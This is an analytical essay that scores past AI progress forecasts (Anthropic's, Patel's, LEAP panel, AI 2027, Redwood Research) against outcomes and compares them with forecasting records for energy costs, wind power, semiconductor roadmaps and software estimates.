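| GPT-5 will be a smaller step than GPT-4.5 was | Doubtful. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about a year of progress on Epoch AI's index |
| Reinforcement learning will not help much where answers are hard to check | Partly right. METR found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result |
| Software agents break down once a codebase is complex | Mostly wrong. The 50% time horizon has risen from one hour to about 40, and agents have written compilers and browsers |
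| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will turn out to be misleading | Wrong in mathematics |

The claim in the first row was about larger pretraining runs. ryan_greenblatt thinks GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, so it was a weak test of that claim.

Progress in mathematics undermined Ruthenis's list of predictions the most. Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would lead to maths "being solved", but added that if it did, the other predictions might no longer hold. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The remaining predictions at least need to be reviewed before anyone relies on them. Ruthenis had overestimated progress on the FrontierMath benchmark, though, expecting AI to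 beat it by the end of 2025, when the best score was about 41%.

A commenter rightly objected at the time that the developments Ruthenis said would change the forecast, such as AI making people unnecessary for decisions, were so close to AGI that nobody could have used them to discover a mistake early. Forecasts based on lists of limits need smaller, earlier tests as much as forecasts based on lists of fixes do.

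The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on one missing ability, learning on the job. Patel (2025) argued in June that large companies were slow to use AI mainly because it is hard to get normal, humanlike work out of models that lack this ability. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train a model to do that, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day.

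Patel also used the market for reinforcement learning environments as evidence. Companies were paying suppliers to teach models to use Excel and web browsers. Patel reasoned that this would be a waste of money if the companies expected models to be able to learn such skills by themselves soon. Patel therefore expected slower progress, although Barnett and colleagues expected a jump because of the same purchases.

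Patel forecast that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching humans at it could take another five to ten years. He also expected models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. The prediction about human-level learning can't be checked for years, but revenue already seems to be growing faster than he forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, compared with about $30 billion for those two companies and xAI at the end of 2025.

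One of Patel's readers explained how revenue could grow so fast while the ability was still missing. A model can keep notes for itself, and a company can collect experience from thousands of copies and train the next version on it. Each copy learns slowly, but the company may master a new job sooner than a person would. A forecast based on a list of missing abilities can therefore be too low even if every item stays missing.

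### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders have the best access to lists of pending improvements, but their most famous forecasts came without one. Dario Amodei, for example, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, which jessicata graded as false. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* agreed, and noted that Amodei had also thought AI might be writing nearly all code by about March 2026. Amodei named no improvements that would get AI to 90%, so it is unclear whether the forecast missed because an expected improvement failed or because companies were slow to use what they had.

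People would have learned little about progress from the forecast even if it had come true. Redwood Research noted that AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed in 2025, yet staff said it made them only 20–40% faster.

Anthropic's official forecast was much bolder. In advice to the US government in March 2025, the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface a remote worker can use, and work on its own for hours, days or weeks. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said at the end of August 2025 that things were "pretty well on track", according to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*.

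Anthropic had listed what the AI would be able to do, but not which improvements would make that possible. It had also made no predictions for the months in between, as Redwood Research complained. Redwood therefore made the forecast checkable by specifying that powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all of AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The forecast would fail if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true. It estimated that Anthropic gave it 50%, but was less sure of that figure because Anthropic used "expect" in some statements and "could" in others.

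Redwood also worked out the intermediate milestones to expect if Anthropic was right, mostly by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. On that timeline, by September 2026 AI would make research engineers about five times as fast and would usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months. By December it would automate research engineering almost completely.

The productivity gain looks ahead of that schedule, since Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, though such reports have often been too high. Task length is far behind schedule. Redwood proposed halving METR's horizons to estimate how models would do on a company's own engineering tasks, which reduces 40 hours to 20, far short of many months. The limits that METR found in November on what AI could do alone also suggest that task length is behind. One part of Amodei's description,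 proving unsolved theorems, has come true on time. The whole forecast has about seven months left and would need very fast progress to come true.

Redwood's own expectations were too low. Its main reason for doubt was METR's trend, which it extrapolated to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. The November figure was about 40 hours, or 1.3 doublings higher.

The predicted dates in forecasts like Anthropic's can also move later. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 essay by Benjamin Todd, recalled that Amodei had said on Patel's podcast 20 months earlier to expect something much like AGI in two to three years. Amodei was still saying two to three years. The commenter compared him to Elon Musk, who had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015. Amodei's later forecast did give a date, so people will be able to tell whether it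 failed.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Knowing how other people did on the same kind of question helps in judging whether insiders forecast better. The largest regular source of other people's forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes LEAP's members as AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) says the panel answers questions every month. LEAP also has comparable answers from the general public.

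Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and published a comparison of its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table also includes the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd, higher than most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
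| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, well above the average of every group: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
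| AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026 |

The researchers' median was 28 years late. Todd did little better in 2025, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He says this was partly because he believed that solving hard problems with known answers was very different from having new insights. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

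The time horizon is the most useful row because it can be compared with the trend. A 50% horizon of 40 hours normally goes with an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, so the panel's typical answer of three hours looks 1.2 to 1.7 doublings too low. In late 2025 Redwood Research also got three hours for the end of 2026, just by extending METR's long-run trend. Most of the panel therefore predicted no more progress than a simple extrapolation would have. Todd forecast six hours, which is almost exactly the result of doubling GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes every 135 days, the rate ryan_greenblatt had measured for the first part of 2025. Todd beat most of the panel, but extrapolating the trend from a later starting date would have done as well.

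Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too slow a pace elsewhere. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd put many forecasts halfway between that trend and the old one. Todd had also mistakenly projected benchmark scores by adding percentage points. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

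A different group did much better on benchmarks over a single year. The 421 people in the survey that closed in January 2025 came mainly from the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
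|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The starting scores for the first two benchmarks and FrontierMath include o3. Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but many respondents who explained their answers had also assumed two- or threefold growth, when revenue grew roughly 4.8-fold in the year. Respondents had doubted that companies would want to publish Cybench scores suggesting their models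 were good at hacking.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks over the next year than people who expected it later, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate.

### Too bold or too cautious

Todd concludes from 18 months of forecasts that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and experts less so. Mostly, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that something they promised in six months would arrive in six to 18 months.

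jessicata's yearly review of predictions, which covers those about 2025, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most had overestimated progress. Someone thought that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where the best model reached 37.2%. There were errors in the other direction too. In 2023 jessicata had expected models to go on failing some simple word puzzles, and reasoning models solved them.

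These findings are compatible because they concern different people. jessicata collects notable public predictions, which mostly come from people who expect rapid progress. Everyone on LEAP's panel gets the same questions, including people who would never have volunteered a prediction about FrontierMath.

The grading method also affects how accurate forecasters look. One prediction in jessicata's review gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. It was correctly graded "False", but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one about nine months after the deadline, whereas the median researcher's forecast was off by 28 years. True-or-false grading makes bold forecasters look bad for setting early deadlines, even though their forecasts were sometimes much closer than other people's. Todd grades company leaders more leniently, allowing their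 forecasts to be off by up to a year.

jessicata's period also ended earlier, in December 2025, while Todd's continued through most of 2026, when progress was faster, at least at Anthropic by METR's estimate. Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. That prediction was still undecided at the time of jessicata's review, but it came true on METR's tasks in February 2026.

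Todd's method is also biased towards finding that people were too cautious. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd graded them in October. By then it was clear that a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was too low, but nobody could yet show that a forecast for December was too high, because the results could still rise. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. This bias can't explain a score of 94% where most of the panel had expected less than 32%, but it's a reason to wait until January before ranking the groups.

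### How far reality has kept up with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most forecasts because it makes many numerical predictions. Its authors grade it by pace, which is how fast a measure has risen divided by how fast it rises in the scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third.

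Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so the group averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

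Part of the scenario's apparent error on time horizons came from a mistake in a chart. The curve the group published in April 2025, which critics used to judge the forecast, did not match the group's own model. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario's dates.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. The group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that actual progress was catching up with the scenario.

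The scenario was weakest on politics and public opinion. It had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group thinks people would have heard if that had happened. The group's biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in a survey of the public's concerns. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it put the largest company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

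The forecast behind *AI 2027* drew partly on a list of missing abilities, through the "benchmarks and gaps" method. But a pace of 65% or 90% doesn't show whether Lifland was right to allow six months for AI to learn to work without clear feedback. Checking such estimates would require knowing when each gap closed, which is difficult to establish because most of the gaps had no agreed test.

### Why these forecasts hardly test a catalogue

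Only ryan_greenblatt's eight-hour case connected particular improvements to a gain on a named measure by a stated date, and it came from outside the AI companies. jessicata's review contains one other prediction in roughly this form, with a problem, a fix, a date and a probability. A writer called Testingthewaters gave about a 75% chance that research into models that keep learning as they read would, by 1 February 2026, produce a small model that was as good as GPT-4 and had effectively no limit on how much it could take in. When the review came out, that date had not passed, and the writer was unsure whether the closest published method would work at that scale.

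Longer public lists exist, but they contain predictions of events. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, closes each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. A hit rate of 48% could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely each event seemed beforehand. The record also can't be used to test whether adding up expected improvements gives better forecasts than extending a trend, because the predictions don't add up to a total.

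Company leaders' forecasts are the closest thing the public has to an insider's view, and they were more accurate than the experts' on mathematics and revenue. That may be because leaders knew about specific improvements. It may equally be because they believed in the faster trend earlier than others did, or because they have commercial reasons to be optimistic and progress happened to be fast. Scoring the research plans that leaders had at the time could separate these explanations, but no AI company seems to have published such a plan.

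## What longer records in other technologies show

Unlike AI, other industries have decades of experts' forecasts and trend extrapolations to check. In energy, simple trend extrapolations have usually been more accurate than experts' forecasts, though both underestimated progress. In software development, experts' estimates have been about as accurate as those from formal models. Chipmakers published a list of their unsolved problems and stayed on most of their trends for decades, until a limit on heat ended one of them.

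### Energy costs

The most direct comparison is Meng, Way and colleagues' *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They produced forecasts of 2019 costs from various earlier years and checked them against the actual costs. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (devices that make hydrogen from water). The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an institute linked to one of the researchers.

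The expert forecasts came from elicitations, and the others came from four statistical models based on two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, has costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law ties the cost to the total amount that manufacturers have produced so far:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies a product's cost by 2^(−b), where b is a constant for that technology. The fraction saved, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. If production grows by a fixed percentage each year, this rule gives the same forecast as one in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and the two performed almost equally well on data for 62 technologies. Their forecasts differ when growth in production changes.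 AI forecasters have a similar choice between extrapolating the time horizon by date and by effective compute. Those forecasts would differ if companies could no longer get enough chips.

The models forecast costs more accurately than the experts did. Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. In Meng and colleagues' new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The width of a model's range can be based on past errors, as in Farmer and Lafond's error formula, but an expert has to guess how wide the range should be.

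Both methods were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* suggests that new climate policies and market forces had changed the whole sector. Such a change can make a trend line and a panel of experts wrong at the same time, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right. It also means that the six technologies are not six independent tests. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases, and the ranges of some expert forecasts included the actual cost.

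Batteries for electric trucks are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts, which together pointed to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024. A learning rate of 28% fits past prices almost perfectly, but fitting past prices is easier than predicting future ones. The paper's own forecast for 2050 is $27, which would require only about four more doublings of production. At the recent growth rate of 60% a year, those would take about six years, so the forecast implies that growth will slow a great deal. The learning curve can't be used to predict when that will happen.

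Experts can also be too optimistic about costs. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) report that forecasts overstated cost reductions in nuclear power and understated them in offshore wind.

It may help to ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. The forecaster then looks up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%. Someone forecasting AI progress could similarly ask insiders what kind of fix each improvement on their lists is, then estimate its gain from past fixes of that kind.

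### Wind power

Two surveys of wind experts help explain why experts get costs wrong, because the respondents also estimated where the savings would come from. In 2015, 163 experts forecast the cost of electricity from new wind farms, including construction, operation and financing. Their median forecast was a fall of 24–30% by 2030, with a 10% chance of more than 40%, according to *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* (2016). By 2019, five years into the sixteen-year forecast period, onshore costs had already fallen by 28–36% and offshore costs by 28–49%, at least as much as the experts had expected by 2030.

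The experts were right about the most important cause. They expected larger turbines to save the most money, and turbines grew even faster than they had predicted:

| Turbines | Typical size in 2014 | Expected by 2030 | Actual in 2019 | Share of expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, North America | 1.9 MW | 3.25 MW | 2.5 MW (US only) | 44% |
| Onshore, Europe | 2.5 MW | 3.75 MW | 3.1 MW | 48% |
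| Offshore, Europe | 3.4 MW | 11 MW | 7.0 MW | 47% |

Turbines had grown by almost half the expected amount in less than a third of the time. The experts may also have underestimated how much auctions, which many governments had begun using to award contracts, would push prices down. Rising demand let offshore suppliers make foundations and other parts on a larger scale. Interest rates and steel prices also fell, but the organisers had told respondents to ignore such changes, which explain only a small part of the error.

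For onshore wind, extending the trend would have been no better than relying on the experts' forecasts. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* puts the learning rate from 2014 to 2019 at two to four times the long-term rate. For offshore wind, it would have been worse. Some studies had found that offshore costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so a trend line would probably have kept rising. The experts correctly predicted that costs would start to fall, but greatly underestimated how fast. This is good evidence that people close to a technology can foresee a change of direction that past data do not show.

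For onshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to know about whole turbines or the wider market, rather than single components, and to know more than one region. For offshore wind, those the organisers had picked in advance as leading experts did better. It made no difference whether experts worked for a manufacturer, a developer or a university. The more accurate experts also expected lower costs and were less certain about them. Someone forecasting AI progress might therefore get a better estimate of the total gain from a person who oversees a whole training programme than from an engineer who repairs graders, even if the engineer knows more about that one fix.

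The 140 experts in the second survey, in 2020, expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half of what the first group had predicted, mainly because they were starting from a much lower cost. They expected percentage reductions similar to those forecast in 2015. For onshore wind, their forecasts implied a learning rate of 13%, in line with the long-term average but far below the recent rate of 35–46%, so they did not expect the recent pace to last.

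Their answers also show how much an incomplete list can leave out. Experts expected savings from cheaper construction and operation, higher output, longer project lives and cheaper financing. A forecast based mainly on construction costs would probably include at most 45% of these savings. That is lower than the 60% assumed for the invented AI company's past lists, though the wind figure is a forecast.

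AI differs from energy in ways that could help either method. Some energy cost records go back decades, while METR's time horizons begin with models from 2019. But the cost of onshore wind fell by only about half of one halving in five years, whereas the invented time horizon doubles every four months, so a mistake about the rate of progress would show up much sooner in AI. Wind experts also had no control over auctions or interest rates, but an AI company can decide when to release a fix, so its staff should be better at predicting dates. Finally, cheaper wind power increases demand for turbines, which lowers costs further, but turbines can't do the research that improves them. If AI speeds up AI research, extending an old trend is more likely to give too low a forecast.

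### The chip industry's red bricks

Chip industry trade associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly published a long list of problems the industry needed to solve, called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), starting with an update in 1998. It set out what chips and factories would have to achieve each year for about 15 years ahead, including line widths and the thickness of insulating layers.

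The tables used colours to mark how close the industry was to meeting each requirement. White meant that manufacturers could already meet it. Yellow meant that they knew a solution but could not yet manufacture it, and red meant "Manufacturable solutions are not known". Engineers called a red entry a red brick, which Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, also defined as something that requires billions of dollars of research and development. In an edition from the early 2000s, most of the red areas were within the next five years.

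There seems to be no published count of how many red bricks the industry resolved on time, and making one would be difficult because new editions moved the dates. But the industry met some of its most important targets. Under the 1999 schedule, the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines, was to shrink from 180 nanometres in 1999 to 35 in 2014. By 2014, manufacturers were making memory chips below 30 nanometres.

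Engineers had been too pessimistic about such limits before. In a talk included in a National Academies report, Dr Doering of Texas Instruments recalled joining the company when chip features were about 2 microns wide. Engineers then expected optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits, to stop working at about 1 micron. By the time of the talk, it had reached about 0.1 micron.

A solution could also arrive very late without stopping the trend. The industry hoped to introduce extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 2000s, but chipmakers did not use it in volume until the end of the 2010s. In the meantime, they kept shrinking circuits by exposing a layer several times with the light they already used. A forecast of a slowdown based on this delay would have been wrong for years.

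The roadmap started from the trend and listed the problems the industry had to solve to stay on it. Adding the gains from those solutions to the trend would have counted the same progress twice. Redwood Research raised the same objection to expecting a jump in AI progress from better training tasks.

But some limits do end a trend. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to make transistors smaller without making chips hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly

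power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its previous size. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Since its area also halves, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Each generation of chips could therefore run about 40% faster without extra cooling.

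In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off. With a constant voltage, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor uses about as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

According to Kahng, the 2001 roadmap forecast that processors' clock speeds would double about every three years until 2010. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 2 GHz in late 2001, so that rate would have led to 16 GHz. Ordinary desktop processors in 2010 still ran at less than 4 GHz, which made the forecast about two doublings too high. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the added transistors to put several processors on each chip.

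Industry insiders had foreseen the problem. In early 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. His warning concerned an input the trend depended on, and it was more useful than a general list of unsolved problems, most of which engineers went on to solve. For AI, a comparable warning might concern the supply of chips or the number of usable training tasks.

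The clock-speed trend broke after traditional scaling had worked for about 30 years, several times longer than the period METR has data for. A break in one measure may also leave related measures almost unchanged, so a forecast of effective compute could be right even if a forecast of time horizons based on it was wrong.

Chipmakers had far more control over the outcome than the wind experts. Equipment suppliers learned from the roadmap what their customers would need and when, which helped them meet the schedule. AI companies keep their plans from one another, so their lists are less likely to have this effect on the whole industry. Progress in chips also helped with further progress, because engineers ran their design software on faster computers. Even so, growth stayed roughly exponential for decades without its rate speeding up, while the cost of building a factory rose steeply. This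 is a reason to be cautious about forecasting that AI progress will accelerate just because AI helps with research. But people still did most of the research on chips, and AI could eventually take over much more of the work than design software did.

### Software projects

An estimate for a software project is more like a single entry on an insiders' list, because the engineer estimates how long a particular piece of work will take. These estimates are usually optimistic, and projects take on average 30–40% more effort than estimated. When developers give a range that they are 90% sure of, the actual effort falls inside it only 60–70% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges would need to be 1.6 to 2 times as wide to reach 90%.

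In many fields, simple formulas predict better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote in 1986 that in some 90 studies, on subjects from football results to liver disease, barely half a dozen showed even a weak advantage for the expert. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, found a different pattern in 16 studies that compared experts with formal models:

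| Studies | Experts more accurate | Models more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 10 | 6 |
| The six field studies | 3 | 3 |
| Experts had more information than the models | 7 | 5 |
| Both had the same information | 3 | 1 |

The field studies are the most realistic, and none of them found a large difference. The experts also did well without extra information, so it doesn't seem to explain their results, but only four studies tested this. Inside information can help, but it can also make people's estimates worse, because irrelevant details can strongly affect them.

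Whether the model suited the company mattered more. Models with standard settings did worse than the average expert in four studies, better in one, and had mixed results in one. Models based on data from the same company or similar ones did better than the average expert in four studies, worse in two, and had mixed results in three. This suggests comparing an AI company's list with the trend in that company's own AI models. That trend can differ a good deal from the trend across all developers, as METR found with Anthropic.

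Only four of the 16 studies tested a combination of experts and models. The combinations were about as accurate as the best single method, and in one study a simple average of three methods beat each of the three. Combining is therefore useful when a forecaster does not know in advance which method will be best. Past accuracy helps only a little in choosing experts. Among 20 experienced developers, the correlation between accuracy on past and future tasks was 0.40. Comparing two developers' past errors correctly identified the more overoptimistic one 68% of the time.

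In an earlier study, Jørgensen recorded seven teams as they estimated two projects each, one by adding up its tasks and the other as a whole. The whole-project estimates seemed accurate only when someone remembered a very similar project. Without one, adding up the tasks was safer. This favours lists, since no past year of AI research closely matches the next one. But a software project takes longer than predicted when a task is forgotten, whereas AI progress is faster than predicted when an improvement is missing from the list.

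Software developers also have more control over the result than most forecasters do. A team that believes in its estimate may work harder or cut features to meet it, and Jørgensen warns that this may make experts look better at estimating than they are. An AI company could likewise make a forecast come true by moving staff to a fix it had promised for March, possibly at the expense of other improvements. The studies also predate AI coding tools. A team whose tools improve during a project may finish earlier than its old records would suggest.

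### Predicting whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine characteristics of past forecasts and found that only the method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were the most accurate about when something would happen, but more of the experts' predictions eventually came true, even if the date was wrong. This suggests that AI insiders' lists are more reliable about whether a fix will work than about when it will arrive.

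People choose which events to predict, so experts' better hit rate may be partly due to easier questions. Vague predictions are also easier to count as successes. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related study for the US Defense Department, which warned against forecasts with no date, metric or testable event.

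Across all the forecasts that Fye and colleagues examined, predicted events were as likely to happen early as late. Forecasters therefore can't correct AI predictions by simply assuming they are too pessimistic, like those of the wind experts, or too optimistic, like those of software developers.

Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than most. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half to have arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not tell why from their data.

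## When a list justifies departing from the trend

The chip industry's roadmap listed problems that engineers had to solve just to stay on the trend. Ryan Greenblatt views lists of pending AI improvements the same way. His argument, which Redwood Research published in September 2025, was about reinforcement learning environments, but it applies to any such list. If he is right, a list of valuable fixes is no reason to forecast faster progress than usual, because insiders have such a list in every year of ordinary progress.

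### Why insiders always have a list

The trend in AI capabilities is the sum of many advances. Each took hard work, and many looked from the inside as if they would push progress above the trend, but together they only kept progress on it. Greenblatt guessed that one rumoured advance was worth less than a quarter of a year of progress, but added that a quarter of a year "feels huge from the inside". At the invented company, where the time horizon doubles three times a year, a quarter of a year is 0.75 doublings, enough to take the horizon from 8 hours to about 13. The company would need four such advances a year to keep up its usual pace.

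Anyone who extends the trend is already assuming that researchers will find about as much to improve next year as they did last year. Greenblatt describes these advances as "priced in". If insiders had no promising ideas, that would be a reason to forecast a slowdown. Redwood Research attributes the steady supply of ideas to exponential growth in the effort companies put into finding them.

An ordinary list should change a forecast only slightly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one year in five is unusually fast, and that insiders report several large pending fixes before 95% of the fast years and 90% of the others. Such a report should raise a forecaster's probability of a fast year only from 20% to 21%. Without such a report, the probability should fall to 11%.

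Greenblatt doesn't think the trend has to continue. Advances could dry up, and the curve could be the early part of an S-curve or be bending upwards. A breakthrough could also be big enough to break the trend. He counts perhaps two in about 20 years: AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that showed what large neural networks could do, and the start of large-scale pretraining with OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. That suggests one a decade, though he would also accept one every seven years or every twenty, so the chance in any given year is between 5% and 14%. He thinks a forecaster should give each striking new advance some chance of beating the trend. He did so himself in early 2025, when he found an eight-hour time horizon by August plausible, but he later decided he had been too optimistic.

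He considers reasoning models a lesser advance that probably made 2025 somewhat faster than the trend. Epoch AI found a clearer effect. In April 2026 it fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. Aschenbrenner had included longer reasoning in his list in June 2024, so a listed improvement can change the pace of progress.

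### Arguments for a jump

People who expected a jump from better environments countered that companies had only just started to take environments seriously, so past progress could not have depended on them. Greenblatt replied that the people and money would have to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Companies have always moved effort towards whatever looks most promising, and the trend already includes the benefits of doing so. Suppose a team adds 1.0 doubling by repairing environments and would have added 0.8 by continuing its previous project. The list would show a gain of 1.0, but progress would rise only 0.2 above the trend.

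Greenblatt allowed for an exception if environments turn out to be a far better use of resources than anything else and companies have so far missed most of the benefit. He saw little public evidence for that, though he expected environments to improve a great deal. A company could buy a million environments at $1,000 each for $1 billion. But if people have to build most of them, the supply will take time to grow, so the gains will arrive gradually.

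One reader of the post doubted that companies move their effort so efficiently. The argument that they do resembles the theory that a share price already reflects everything investors know, which depends on somebody being free to act on each opportunity. AI companies are short of people and can test only a limited number of ideas, so a large gain could go unused. Another reader estimated the delay from how long companies took to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots, which was about a year and a half for Anthropic and more than two years for Google. By that standard, companies might not do reinforcement learning well until 2026 or 2027.

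A shortage of people is a good explanation for a backlog of fixes. But companies were short of people in earlier years too, so there has probably always been a backlog, and past progress reflects how fast they worked through it. A backlog justifies a forecast above the trend only if it has become unusually large or companies are about to clear it faster.

Another argument was that AI would soon be able to build good environments by itself, and that progress would then speed up sharply. Greenblatt expected no sudden change, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone. He guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of environments, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. The 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 suggests an 80% horizon of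 seven to ten hours, which is 1.3 to 1.8 doublings short of 24 hours. At the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for the period since 2023, models would reach 24 hours between May and July 2027. Greenblatt was right that models would not reach that horizon within a year, but his estimate of three years now looks more than a year too long.

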